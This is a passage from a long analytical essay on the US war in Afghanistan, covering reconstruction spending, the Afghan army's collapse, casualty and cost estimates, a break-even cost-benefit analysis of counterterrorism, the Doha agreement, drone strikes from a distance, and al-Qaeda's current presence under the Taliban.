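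American aims also changed from destroying al-Qaeda to building a state, then to fighting an insurgency, and finally to leaving, which made progress hard to judge. During the surge the Pentagon changed its method of rating Afghan units five times, and the highest rating became "independent with advisors", although the aim was a force that needed no advisers.

These explanations do not carry equal weight. Pakistan's shelter kept the Taliban alive, and abuses by the government's allies helped them recruit. Fixing one problem would have left the other. Many of the officials who told SIGAR that success was never likely spoke after the government had fallen, when failure was easier to see. But some doubts were on record much earlier. Gene Aloise, SIGAR's acting head, told reporters that its quarterly reports had shown a growing number of districts falling to the Taliban (Defense One, 2025).

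### What reconstruction cost

SIGAR published its final report on 3 December 2025 (Arroyo 2025, *Special Inspector General Publishes Afghanistan Audit*) and closed the following month. According to the report, the United States appropriated $144.7 billion for reconstruction from 2002 to mid-2021. The total through 30 June 2025 is $148.2 billion, which includes nearly $3.5 billion for Afghanistan after the withdrawal, most of it humanitarian aid.

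| Part of the $148.2 billion | Amount |
|---|---|
| Afghan security forces and other security aid | $88.8 billion |
| Government and development | $35.9 billion |
| Humanitarian aid | $7.1 billion |
| Running the American embassy, aid agency and auditors | $16.3 billion |

Both totals leave out the cost of the American war, which SIGAR puts at $763 billion, and $14.2 billion for resettling Afghan refugees in the United States. They also leave out $3.5 billion of frozen Afghan central bank assets that the United States moved into a fund for Afghans. The Pentagon never told SIGAR what it spent on its own personnel who trained Afghan forces, so building those forces cost more than reported. But appropriations are only permission to spend, and agencies had reported paying out only $137.3 billion. Even that figure may be too high, because the Pentagon recorded some money as spent when it had only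 moved it between accounts.

SIGAR identified $26.0 billion to $29.2 billion in waste, fraud and abuse. Fraud made up only $594 million. Most of the rest was legal spending that achieved little, including $7.3 billion on programmes against the drug trade. The Pentagon spent $486 million on 20 transport aircraft that barely flew, and 16 of them were later sold as scrap for $32,000. In Helmand it built a $36 million command centre that the general in charge there had asked it not to build, and nobody used it. But when SIGAR inspected 90 roads, schools, hospitals and other civilian sites in late 2024, 78 were working as intended.

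### The collapse of the Afghan forces

SIGAR counted 7,423 American air strikes in Afghanistan in 2019, the most since at least 2009, and senior Afghan officials said their forces were regaining territory. After the Doha agreement of February 2020, the United States sharply reduced those strikes. It also pressed the Afghan government to release 5,000 Taliban prisoners, many of whom returned to fighting.

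In May 2021 the contractors who maintained the Afghan air force's planes began to leave. The army relied on aircraft for supplies because it could not move enough by road. As fewer planes could fly, units ran short of ammunition, food and water. The air force had not been expected to manage alone until at least 2030.

The Taliban attacked some bases and negotiated the surrender of others. Each surrender gave the next garrison less reason to expect help, so even soldiers willing to fight had an incentive to accept a deal. By July the Taliban controlled about half the country's districts. They captured their first provincial capital, Zaranj, on 6 August, and 33 of the 34 provinces within ten days. President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August. The 215th Corps in Helmand, which had collapsed in 2015, fought on for two more days.

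President Biden had said in July that 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police faced about 75,000 Taliban. Many of the 300,000 were "ghosts", invented men whose pay corrupt officers kept. On 14 August, when the Taliban held most of the country, the payroll system still listed 112,924 police and showed 93.5% of them as present for duty. Khalid Payenda, a former acting finance minister, guessed that the army and police really totalled 40,000 to 50,000 at best. If he was roughly right, the Taliban may have outnumbered the government's forces.

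Storch (2023), the Pentagon's inspector general, cited to Congress a National Security Council review which found that the collapse happened faster than American intelligence, the Afghan government or even the Taliban expected. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, reported that SIGAR's interim review in May 2022 called the decision by two American presidents to withdraw troops and contractors the "single most important factor" in the collapse. SIGAR's full review in 2023 listed that decision first among six short-term causes, which also included Ghani's habit of replacing commanders with loyalists and his government's lack of a national security plan. The full review also listed eight older causes, such as corruption, poorly trained advisers and an army modelled too closely on the American one.

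SIGAR's evidence on morale comes largely from former Afghan officials and officers, who have reason to blame the Americans for leaving. The Pentagon and State Department refused SIGAR access to their staff, and the Pentagon disputed some of SIGAR's conclusions. But the evidence that the army was short of aircraft and supplies does not depend on claims about morale. Those shortages make it likely that the withdrawal determined when the army collapsed, and that older weaknesses had left the army unable to survive alone.

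Former officials still disagree about whether a small American force could have prevented the collapse. Andrew Natsios, who ran the American aid agency under Bush, told SIGAR that such a force could have stayed indefinitely, as in South Korea. Michael Cohen of Tufts University thought the speed of the collapse proved that staying longer would have made no difference. The speed shows only that the army could not fight without American help, which Natsios's plan would have kept in place. But the Taliban had been gaining ground even while the Americans were there, and had threatened to resume attacks on them if they stayed past May 2021.

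The Afghanistan War Commission has not yet given its verdict, and has asked Congress to let it report in August 2027 instead of August 2026. By the end of July 2026, it had interviewed 307 people and received White House records of the 2009 surge debate and the 2021 withdrawal (Afghanistan War Commission, 2026), but it was still waiting for other important documents on both.

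## What the war cost, and how to weigh it against what it prevented

The war killed about 176,000 people in Afghanistan between October 2001 and August 2021, and related fighting killed about 67,000 in Pakistan. Neta Crawford and Catherine Lutz compiled both estimates for the Costs of War project at Brown University. The project's director wants the United States to avoid "another 25 years of forever wars" (Savell 2026, *Reflecting on 25 Years of Forever Wars Post-9/11*), so it is worth checking what the researchers included in each total. A-Mark Foundation's *Afghanistan War* gives their exact figure for Afghanistan, 176,206, which is far more precise than the evidence allows.

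### Deaths that researchers could count

| Group | Killed in Afghanistan | Killed in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 46,300 | 24,100 |
| Government soldiers and police | 69,100 | 9,300 |
| Taliban and other fighters | 52,900 | 32,800 |
| American troops | 2,300 | Few |
| Allied troops | 1,100 | None |
| Contractors for the American military | 3,900 | 100 |
| Journalists and aid workers | 500 | 200 |

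The numbers for American and allied troops are nearly complete because their governments recorded every death. The Pentagon's total is slightly higher, about 2,460, because it includes troops who died elsewhere in the same operations. Another 20,770 Americans were wounded. The contractor figure is partly an estimate because many contractors were foreigners whose employers did not report their deaths. The Afghan government kept its military losses secret for much of the war, so that figure depends on occasional statements by officials. The count of dead Taliban is the least reliable because it relies heavily on claims by the forces fighting them.

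The best records of civilian casualties come from UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan. Its *Left behind* (2026) reports more than 40,000 civilians killed and more than 77,000 wounded between January 2009, when UNAMA began counting systematically, and the Taliban's return. Subtracting UNAMA's figure from the Costs of War total leaves roughly 6,000 civilian deaths for the first seven years, including the bombing of 2001, which is probably too low. UNAMA also required several independent sources for each incident, so it missed deaths in places its staff could not reach. Crawford called the Costs of War count for all the post-2001 wars "likely a vast undercount", according to The Intercept (2021).

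The Taliban and other insurgents caused much of this harm. They inflicted most of the civilian casualties in 2019, when 3,403 civilians died, according to UN News' *Afghanistan* (2020). Improvised bombs, including those carried by suicide attackers, caused 42% of civilian deaths and injuries that year, according to UNAMA's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*. Deaths from Taliban bombs are still part of the war's toll, but the totals are not a count of people the Americans killed. Afghanistan was also at war before the Americans came, and some of these people might have died had that war continued.

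Death counts leave out the damage to survivors. In 2024 and 2025 UNAMA interviewed 195 victims and relatives of victims, and 84% had lost money through medical bills, funerals, ruined homes or lost work. Some were living in the wreckage of houses that bombs or shells had destroyed. Fewer than half had sought justice, compensation or help, and 64% of those who did got nothing. Payments from governments or foreign forces ranged from $67 to more than $90,000.

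### Indirect deaths and displacement

Wars also kill people through hunger, disease and complicated births when they destroy hospitals, farms and jobs. Demographers normally estimate these indirect deaths by comparing death rates before and during a war. Savell's *How Death Outlives War* explains that nobody can do this for Afghanistan, because the Soviet invasion disrupted the last attempt at a census, in 1979, and the country has no working system for registering births and deaths.

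Savell estimates 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths across Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The estimate assumes four indirect deaths for every direct one, an average from other wars, according to a press release on Common Dreams. The same ratio would give about 700,000 indirect deaths in Afghanistan alone. But the ratio varies widely between wars. Savell cites the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where violence caused about a tenth of three million war deaths between 1999 and 2003. That is about nine indirect deaths for each direct one, a ratio that would bring the Afghan figure to about 1.6 million.

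However, SIGAR wrote in 2021 that the death rate among Afghan children under five had fallen by more than half between 2000 and 2019. It might have fallen further in peacetime, but the foreign aid that helped lower it came with the war. Savell says her report does not try to separate the effects of the war from those of bad government, sanctions, drought and earlier wars. Her figure gives a sense of scale, but it is not an estimate of how many more Afghans died than would have died without the invasion.

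The anthropologist David Vine and colleagues estimated for the Costs of War project in 2021 that the fighting had driven 5.9 million Afghans and 3.7 million Pakistanis from their homes. These totals include people who later went back. More than five million refugees from earlier wars returned to Afghanistan after 2001, and a full account would have to weigh their return against the new displacement.

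### Where the trillions come from

Estimates of what the war cost the United States range from under $1 trillion to more than $3 trillion, mostly because they include different things. SIGAR's figures of $763 billion for the war and $148 billion for reconstruction total $911 billion. The Costs of War estimate of September 2021 is two and a half times as large.

| Costs of War item | Amount | Running total |
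|---|---|---|
| War budgets of the Pentagon and State Department | $1,115 billion | $1,115 billion |
| Increases in the Pentagon's ordinary budget | $433 billion | $1,548 billion |
| Veterans' care so far | $233 billion | $1,781 billion |
| Interest so far on money borrowed for the war | $532 billion | $2,313 billion |

The increase in the Pentagon's ordinary budget is the most debatable of these costs. Crawford attributed part of its growth after 2001 to the war, for example because the army raised pay to keep soldiers, but nobody knows what Congress would have spent otherwise. Veterans' care is clearly a cost of the war.

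Taxpayers have to pay the interest on money borrowed for the war, but adding it to the original spending is a poor way to compare costs and benefits. If Congress had raised taxes in 2001 to pay for the same war, there would have been no interest, but the war would have used the same soldiers, aircraft and fuel. The government paid interest so that it could collect the money from taxpayers later. A cost-benefit analysis should count either the spending when it happened or the later repayments discounted to their value at that time, but not both.

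The $2.3 trillion leaves out most of the care that veterans will need as they age. Brown University estimates that care for veterans of all the post-2001 wars will cost $2.2 trillion to $2.5 trillion from 2001 to 2050. Many of them served in both Afghanistan and Iraq, so this cost can't be divided precisely between the wars. Afghanistan and Pakistan account for about 48% of war-zone spending in the project's estimate. Assigning them the same share of veterans' care, and removing what the table already counts, would bring the total to about $3.2 trillion, excluding future interest. Brown University's 2013 estimate of $1.6 trillion included future care, so it isn't directly comparable with the $2.3 trillion.

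People often quote a much larger number, $8 trillion, which covers all the post-2001 wars. According to The Intercept, that total includes $2.1 trillion for Iraq and Syria, $355 billion for Somalia and other parts of Africa, and $1.1 trillion for security inside the United States. Most of the rest is future veterans' care. Costs of War estimates that all these wars had directly killed 905,000 to 940,000 people by 2023, about a quarter of them in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

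### Political costs

In October 2001, 90% of Americans approved of military action in Afghanistan, and 62% approved in 2021 when President Biden announced that all the troops would leave by September. Maxey (2025), in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, used these and other polls to study how the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq affected public opinion. She found that the Americans who called the Afghan war a mistake were always a minority, whereas by 2005 half thought the Iraq war was a mistake. Confidence in the military rose during the two wars, while confidence in Congress and the White House fell. But the wars overlapped for years, and Americans had other reasons to lose faith in politicians, including the 2008 financial crisis.

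Scholars disagree about whether the American public became less willing to fight. Mueller (2024), in *A Return to US Casualty Aversion*, treats the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as exceptions to a general American reluctance to accept casualties. Maxey finds no lasting public refusal to support the use of force. Americans lost interest in spreading democracy, which only 14% called a very important goal in 2003, but they kept judging each proposed war separately.

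The war strained some alliances. The Dutch government collapsed in February 2010 because its parties could not agree on keeping troops in Uruzgan province, and the troops came home that August. A German colonel ordered an air strike near Kunduz that killed dozens of civilians, and a former German defence minister and the country's top general lost their posts over how it was handled. But NATO members kept fighting together for nearly two decades, so permanent harm is harder to show.

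It is harder to show that the war distracted the United States from other threats. The Pentagon said in its 2018 strategy that competition with China and Russia had replaced terrorism as its main concern, and that America's military advantage had been eroding. It did not say how much of that erosion was due to Afghanistan, and for several years the war in Iraq took more troops and money than the one in Afghanistan. The best-documented diversion of resources was from Afghanistan to Iraq.

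The record on detention and killing abroad is clearer. Within days of the September 11 attacks, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. Maxey writes that this law helped the government hold prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and wiretap people without ordinary warrants, and that presidents were still relying on it in 2017 for operations against the Islamic State in Syria. The government held about 780 men at Guantánamo and never charged most of them. In 2011 the United States killed the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, without trial in a drone strike in Yemen. According to Costs of War's *Social & Political Costs*, the United States has carried out counterterrorism operations in at least 85 countries.

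Savell argues that the pattern continues in the Trump administration's air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific. The administration has called the alleged smugglers terrorists, but it has not based those strikes on the 2001 law. The habit of killing suspects far from any battlefield carried over, though later presidents might have developed it without the Afghan war. No dollar value for any of these political harms would be credible, so the calculation below excludes them.

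### How many attacks the war had to prevent

Political scientist John Mueller and engineer Mark Stewart developed a simple way to test whether security spending is worthwhile. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), they calculate how many attacks a measure would have had to prevent to pay for itself, then ask whether that number is believable. This avoids having to guess how many attacks it did prevent. If *C* is the yearly cost and *L* is the loss from one attack, the measure breaks even when it prevents *C*/*L* attacks a year.

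They put the full loss from the September 11 attacks at about $200 billion, which they call a fair but somewhat high estimate. This includes $20 billion for the lives lost, $30 billion for physical damage, and $70 billion to $140 billion for lost economic output as people stopped travelling and businesses closed. They applied the method to security inside the United States and left the wars out. The full Costs of War total, spread over twenty years, is $116 billion a year. To break even, the war therefore had to prevent 0.58 attacks on the scale of September 11 a year, or one about every 21 months.

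| What the cost includes | Total | Per year | Attacks to prevent in 20 years | One every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGAR's figures for war and reconstruction | $0.91 trillion | $46 billion | 4.6 | 4.4 years |
| Costs of War total without interest | $1.78 trillion | $89 billion | 8.9 | 2.2 years |
| Full Costs of War total | $2.31 trillion | $116 billion | 11.6 | 1.7 years |
| The same with future veterans' care | $3.2 trillion | $160 billion | 16 | 1.3 years |

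The calculation assumes that the war was solely responsible for every attack prevented and that preventing attacks was its only benefit. It also doesn't adjust for inflation, but this matters little because Mueller and Stewart use 2010 prices and spending was highest around that year.

Changing the value placed on a life barely affects the number of attacks the war would have had to prevent. Some studies suggest counting deaths from terrorism at double the usual $6 million to $7 million, which would raise the loss from September 11 to $220 billion and lower that number from 11.6 to 10.5. The estimate of economic damage matters more. At the low end of its range, the loss falls to $120 billion and the number rises to 19.

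The table leaves out the value of the lives lost in the war. At $6.5 million per life, the 176,000 people killed in Afghanistan add $1.1 trillion, the cost of nearly six more attacks. The same value per life gives roughly $20 billion for the victims of September 11. An analyst counting only American interests would leave out most of the deaths in Afghanistan, which is hard to defend when the same analysis values each American life at millions of dollars.

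The libertarian Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) suggests a cruder test that counts only lives saved, at $15 million each. By that test, the war would have had to save about 7,700 lives a year to justify its cost, more than twice the number of people who died on September 11. Between those attacks and 2016, Islamist extremists killed about seven people a year in the United States.

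A cheaper programme needs to prevent far fewer attacks to justify its cost. The FBI spends about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, while the war cost almost 40 times as much per year. Mueller and Stewart calculate that if the FBI's work cuts the risk of attacks by 90%, it breaks even when the country would otherwise have suffered one attack like September 11 every 60 years. They accept that some people would find that rate plausible.

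The FBI, airport screeners and soldiers in Afghanistan were often trying to stop the same plots, so any estimate of the war's benefit depends on how much credit the other measures get. Mueller and Stewart assume, generously, that the security measures of 2001 and a more alert public reduce the risk of attack by 45% and that later domestic spending removes another 50%, which leaves only 5% for the war. Terrorists would then have had to attempt nearly twelve attacks like September 11 every year for the war to break even. Crediting the war first makes the domestic spending look far worse.

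### Rare and much larger attacks

Attacks larger than September 11 may be the right ones to count. Mueller and Stewart cite estimates of $1 trillion for a nuclear explosion at an important port and $5 trillion for one at Grand Central Station in New York. Preventing a single $5 trillion attack would have saved about twice what the war cost. To break even on that threat alone, the war had to lower the chance of such an attack by about 2.3 percentage points a year.

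Suppose that without the war al-Qaeda would have carried out an attack like September 11 once every twenty years on average. Preventing all of them would be worth $10 billion a year. Eliminating a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $5 trillion nuclear attack would be worth another $5 billion a year. Together these benefits would justify spending $15 billion a year, an eighth of the war's yearly cost. For the benefits to match the cost, the yearly chance of the nuclear attack would have to be about 2%, or roughly one in three over twenty years.

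Al-Qaeda was interested in such weapons, and bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists in August 2001. But nobody has shown that al-Qaeda ever had the material to build a nuclear bomb.

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) criticise officials for "probability neglect", which means concentrating on how terrible an attack would be and ignoring how unlikely it is. They are right that a large loss still has to be multiplied by its probability, but there is no good way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. A reader who thinks the yearly risk of a nuclear attack was 2% and one who thinks it was 0.02% will reach opposite verdicts on the war, and twenty years without such an attack cannot prove either right.

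### What would have happened without the war

No one can observe the last twenty years without the war, so the break-even figure is only as useful as the reader's estimate of how many attacks were likely. Eleven or twelve seems far too many. Al-Qaeda carried out one such attack in the thirteen years between its founding and the invasion, and it had its Afghan haven for five of those years. Mueller and Stewart found 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States in the following twelve years. They killed 19 people, and few of the plots could plausibly have caused even $500 million in damage. The 2006 airliner plot in London could have been much worse, but al-Qaeda directed it from Pakistan while American troops were in Afghanistan.

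The war's costs also include some of the attacks it provoked or exposed people to. Zenko and Wolf counted 335 Americans killed by terrorism between September 11 and the end of their study, only 51 of them in the United States. More died in Iraq and Afghanistan than in any other foreign countries, and many of them would not have been there without the wars.

Officials in 2001 could not know how weak the threat inside the United States was. Mueller and Stewart write that intelligence agencies thought there might be as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the country. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that security experts expected dozens of attacks like September 11 over many years. If those fears had been correct, even a $2.3 trillion war might have been worth it. The fears are a much better excuse for the decision to invade than for the decision to send 30,000 extra troops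 in 2009, after eight years without the expected attacks.

Supporters of the war could also count the cost of America's reaction as part of the value of preventing an attack, but this treats the decision to fight as an unavoidable result of the attack. Mueller and Stewart call the wars that followed September 11 an "extended cost". If another attack would have led to another $2.3 trillion war, preventing it would have saved about $2.5 trillion, and the Afghan war would have paid for itself by stopping just one. By the same logic, the more a government overspends after one attack, the more it can justify spending to prevent the next. Mueller and Stewart conclude instead that avoiding overreaction is the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure.

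### What the first months cost

The most useful objection to the calculation is that it weighs all twenty years of war together. Al-Qaeda lost its camps in the first three months, and most of the money spent after that went to protecting and building an Afghan state, which was at best an indirect way of keeping al-Qaeda out.

The largest expense was keeping a foreign army in Afghanistan to fight the Taliban on the new government's behalf. Reconstruction took $148 billion, and removing all of it from the full total lowers the 11.6 attacks only to 10.8. Some of the spending bought things that have value apart from counterterrorism, such as schools and clinics, and a complete analysis would credit the war with those.

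The Congressional Research Service put the war's budget through September 2002 at about $21 billion. If spending had been even, the first three months would have cost about $5 billion, but the bombing came early, so $5 billion to $10 billion is a more reasonable guess. Estimates of how many civilians the bombing killed in those months range from about 1,000 to 3,700. Valuing each life at $6.5 million adds $6.5 billion to $24 billion, which could be more than the military operation cost.

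| Period | Estimated cost | Attacks like September 11 it had to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First three months, money only | $5–10 billion | 0.03–0.05 |
| First three months, with civilian deaths | $12–34 billion | 0.06–0.17 |
| First year, money only | $21 billion | 0.1 |
| The remaining nineteen years, money only | $2.29 trillion | 11.5 |

The first months were therefore worth their cost if they reduced the chance of one more such attack by somewhere between 3 and 17 percentage points. A reduction of that size is easy to believe, because the campaign took away al-Qaeda's camps and its government protection. The figures omit dead fighters and later veterans' care, but doubling the cost would not change the conclusion.

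An opinion article on Common Dreams (2021) argues that the United States could have avoided most of its losses by leaving in the summer of 2002. Davis also thinks it should have left then. The table supports them on cost, but it does not show that leaving would have kept al-Qaeda out, and a second invasion a few years later would have cost money too. Still, the United States could have repeated the first year's campaign about once a decade for a tiny fraction of what it spent on staying.

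Keeping a smaller permanent force was another option, but it cost more than the number of soldiers suggests. In 2018, when the United States had roughly 15,000 troops in Afghanistan, a Pentagon official told the Senate that the war was costing $45 billion a year. Of that, $13 billion was for American forces inside the country, $5 billion was for the Afghan army and police, and much of the rest was for logistics. At that price, even the reduced war had to prevent an attack like September 11 every four and a half years to justify its cost.

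## Withdrawing and striking from a distance

The Afghan government fell while the United States was carrying out an agreement it had signed with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, on 29 February 2020. The Afghan government was not a party to the agreement. The United States promised to cut its force from about 13,000 troops to 8,600 within 135 days, and to remove the rest within 14 months, along with allied troops and contractors. In return, the Taliban made promises about terrorism and agreed to start talks with other Afghans.

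### What the Taliban promised

The Taliban agreed to stop al-Qaeda and other groups from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States or its allies. They promised to tell their members not to cooperate with such groups, to prevent the groups from recruiting, training and raising money, and to refuse them visas and passports.

This was much less than President Bush had demanded in September 2001. The Taliban did not have to hand anyone over, renounce al-Qaeda or let Americans inspect the camps. Their promises covered only people who threatened the United States or its allies, so they could host an al-Qaeda member and claim he was not a threat.

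The published agreement provides for no inspectors and has no procedure for settling disputes over Taliban compliance. Nothing public indicates that its two secret annexes gave the Americans a right to visit suspected camps. The United States had to rely on its own intelligence, and early evidence suggested that the Taliban were keeping their ties to al-Qaeda. In May 2020, the UN Monitoring Team reported that the Taliban had consulted al-Qaeda during the negotiations and assured it that they would honour their old ties. That October, Afghan forces killed Husam Abd al-Rauf, a senior al-Qaeda propagandist, in a part of Ghazni province where the Taliban were strong.

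The withdrawal continued anyway, and by January 2021 only 2,500 American troops were left. In April President Biden announced that they would all leave by September. The troops left Bagram, their largest air base, in early July. After Kabul fell on 15 August, American and allied aircraft flew about 124,000 people out of its airport. On 26 August an ISIS-K suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans in the crowd outside the airport. The last American plane left on 30 August.

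By leaving, the United States lost its best means of catching the Taliban breaking their promises, as well as its ability to punish them on the ground. It could still withhold recognition and money, keep up sanctions, and attack from the air.

### Flying from the Gulf

Over-the-horizon counterterrorism means watching and striking a group from bases outside the country where it shelters, with no troops inside. For Afghanistan, the nearest available American bases were in the Persian Gulf. Iran lies between them and Afghanistan, so drones have to fly around it, over the Arabian Sea and then north across Pakistan.

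A Reaper, the main American armed drone, flies at roughly 200 miles an hour and can stay up for about 20 hours with missiles. If *E* is its endurance, *d* the distance to the target and *v* its speed, it can spend *E* − 2*d*/*v* hours over the target. A constant watch then takes *E*/(*E* − 2*d*/*v*) aircraft, not counting time for refuelling and repairs.

| | Base 100 miles away | Base 1,500 miles away |
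|---|---|---|
| Flying there and back | 1 hour | 15 hours |
| Time over the target per flight | 19 hours | 5 hours |
| Aircraft needed for a constant watch | Just over 1 | 4 |

By these figures, the armed drone loses two hours of watching for every 200 miles added to the route, and at 2,000 miles it would have to turn back on arrival. The figures are round, and a drone without missiles can stay up longer.

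The route also depends on Pakistan. Imran Khan, then prime minister, publicly refused in June 2021 to host American bases. Pakistan has denied letting armed drones through, though the Taliban's defence minister accused it of doing so in August 2022. Pakistan could close the route, as it closed Shamsi airfield and NATO's supply roads in 2011, and the United States no longer has bases in Afghanistan to use instead.

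The loss of informants may matter more than the distance. The Americans had worked with an Afghan intelligence service and Afghan commando units, whose members fled, hid or were captured by the Taliban. In December 2021 General Kenneth McKenzie, who had commanded the withdrawal, said that the United States had 1% or 2% of its former ability to look into Afghanistan, but he did not explain how he got that figure.

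Raids on houses also became harder for American commandos, who had flown to Abbottabad from a base in Jalalabad. Without a base like that, the United States can still kill a man from a distance, but it will rarely recover his papers or question anyone living with him. In September 2025, President Trump said he wanted Bagram air base back, and the Taliban refused.

### Two strikes in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after the airport bombing, American commanders expected another attack within hours. They had reports that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. Drone crews saw a white Corolla stop near a building they linked to ISIS-K and followed it for about eight hours. They watched men load containers into it and thought the containers were explosives. When the car pulled into a courtyard near the airport, a drone fired a missile at it.

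The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. He had been giving colleagues lifts and taking water home. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, America's most senior military officer, called the attack a "righteous strike" until reporters traced Ahmadi's movements that day. The Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September. The Air Force's inspector general later blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found that the video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch. He found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

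The search for Zawahiri was much slower. In early 2022 American intelligence officers learned that his wife, his daughter and her children had moved into a house in Kabul, and then identified Zawahiri there. He never went out, but he often stood on the balcony. Officials studied his routine for months and built a model of the house, which they showed to Biden on 1 July. Biden wanted to know how to kill Zawahiri without killing the family. On 31 July a CIA drone fired two missiles at Zawahiri on the balcony. American officials said nobody else died.

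| | 29 August 2021 | 31 July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended target | A car bomb on its way to the airport | A man living in a house |
| Watching before the strike | About eight hours | Months |
| Main evidence | A common type of car, its stops and its cargo | Family members, and repeated sightings of Zawahiri |
| Cost of waiting | Possibly another massacre | Low, unless he moved |
| People killed | Ten civilians | Zawahiri |

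A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence against Ahmadi was. Suppose that 1,000 white Corollas were on Kabul's roads that day, one carried a bomb, and the bomber's car was 100 times more likely than any other to make stops like Ahmadi's. A car that made those stops would still have only about a 9% chance of being the bomber's. These numbers are invented, but matching a car to a vague description can leave a large chance of error even when its behaviour seems very suspicious.

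The 2022 strike worked because Zawahiri stayed in one place. In 2021 the Americans had too little time, and nobody on the ground who could identify Ahmadi. Distance does not explain the difference, because they still had troops at the airport a few miles away then, and as many as six drones followed his car. The 2022 strike is good evidence that the United States can kill a leader from a distance once it has found his home, but not that it can stop a team about to attack. Nobody outside the government knows how many other people the United States has looked for without success.

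Zawahiri's presence in Kabul was also the clearest test of the Doha agreement. The American government said the Taliban had grossly violated it by sheltering him. The Taliban replied that they had not known he was there and that the Americans had broken the agreement by attacking Afghanistan. Their claim of ignorance is hard to believe. Harici, a news website, reports that the house belonged to Sirajuddin Haqqani, the Taliban's interior minister, though other accounts say it belonged to one of his aides. American officials said that members of the Haqqani network moved Zawahiri's family after the strike to hide that the family had lived there.

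The 2022 killing seems to have been the last American strike in Afghanistan. The United States has acknowledged no later one, although it might not announce a covert CIA strike. In September 2026, Western officials were still citing the killing as their example of what American drones could do there, according to The Times of Israel's *25 years after 9/11, al-Qaeda said regrouping in Taliban-run Afghanistan*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. But drones still fly over the country regularly. The Taliban have no defence against them, according to the UN Monitoring Team's *Sixteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025).

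### What al-Qaeda has in Afghanistan now

| Date | Estimate or finding |
|---|---|
| 2023 | UN Monitoring Team: no more than 60 al-Qaeda members |
| December 2025 | UN Monitoring Team: strength unchanged; senior commanders reportedly living in Kabul; 200 to 300 members of al-Qaeda's South Asian affiliate |
| February 2026 | UN Monitoring Team: strength unchanged, and still eager to attack abroad |
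| August 2026 | UN Monitoring Team: strength unchanged; a new al-Qaeda camp in Nuristan, in the north-east |
| September 2026 | Washington Post: at least eight bases set up by al-Qaeda and its offshoots in three years; the Monitoring Team's coordinator puts core members at about 100 at most |

The 2023 figure comes from Omar (2025), who adds that most of the 60 were senior figures in Kabul, Kandahar, Helmand and Kunar. Both 60 and 100 are upper limits, so we can't tell from them whether al-Qaeda grew. The August finding on strength comes from Arab News' *UN says Taliban support fueled deadlier attacks in Pakistan* (2026). The account of the Nuristan camp, where a Uyghur militant group reportedly trained, comes from *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, a summary by Chu Hai College, a Hong Kong college concerned with Chinese interests.

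*The Global State of al-Qa`ida 24 Years After 9/11*, an article in a West Point journal, describes al-Qaeda's infrastructure in Afghanistan as steadily expanding since 2021. The Monitoring Team could still be right about al-Qaeda's strength, because a hundred men can open new camps to train other groups' fighters. The number of provinces where al-Qaeda is present is a poor guide to its growth. The team counted 15 in 2021, when American troops were still leaving, according to Dawn's *Al Qaeda present in 15 Afghan provinces*. The Washington Post counted at least 14 in 2026, but its count included the Islamic State.

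The camps differ from those of the 1990s. Officials told the Post that instructors now teach encryption, artificial intelligence and drones alongside weapons and explosives, and that most recruits come from Afghanistan and nearby countries rather than the Arab world.

The Taliban both protect al-Qaeda and limit what it does. In its December report, the UN Monitoring Team wrote that the Taliban keep al-Qaeda under tight control and restrain its activities abroad when these might endanger Taliban rule. Some al-Qaeda members reportedly hold posts in the Taliban's government and security forces. In summer 2024 Saif al-Adl called Afghanistan a safe haven and urged loyal members to go there to train. Chu Hai College reports that leaders of al-Qaeda's South Asian affiliate in Kabul have received Afghan identity cards. If that is right, the Taliban have probably broken their promise in Doha not to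 give documents to such people.

### Where the UN's information comes from

The Monitoring Team works for two Security Council sanctions committees, one for the Taliban and one for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. It has no spies, no satellites and no power to search buildings. Governments send it written answers and brief its experts, often using secret intelligence. The team publishes what the governments agree on and, where they disagree, prints the competing claims.

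For the December 2025 report, the team wrote to more than 50 governments and international organisations but received fewer replies than in earlier years. A shortage of UN money limited its travel. The team met Taliban representatives in another country in late 2024, and two of its members briefly visited Kabul in November 2025. More members had planned to go, but at the last moment the Taliban's foreign ministry said it might not be able to process the visas in time.

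A reader usually cannot tell which government supplied a claim or how it knew. Even when three governments agree, they may all be repeating the same American briefing. The team warns that fighters can belong to more than one group and that its figures may be wrong. Governments also sometimes contradict one another. In the February 2026 report to the UN Security Council, one says that the Pakistani group Jaish-i-Mohammed had claimed a series of attacks, and another says that the group was defunct.

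Many of these governments also have interests of their own. Pakistan bombs Afghanistan over the TTP, so it has a reason to make the Taliban look guilty. China worries about Uyghur militants and wants the sanctions adjusted now that the Taliban are established in power, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes 12-Month Extension of Monitoring Team Supporting Taliban Sanctions Committee* (2026). When the Council renewed the team's mandate, Russia complained that Western members' focus on human rights was a distraction.

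The Taliban reject the UN monitoring team's report. Their spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, said that al-Qaeda "does not exist at all" in Afghanistan and that the team relied on intelligence services trying to destabilise the region, according to Ariana News' *Mujahid rejects UN sanctions monitoring team’s report on foreign militant groups*. His objection to the sources has some merit, but his denial is not credible, because no government told the team that it believed the Taliban's claim to host no terrorists, and Zawahiri died in Taliban-run Kabul.

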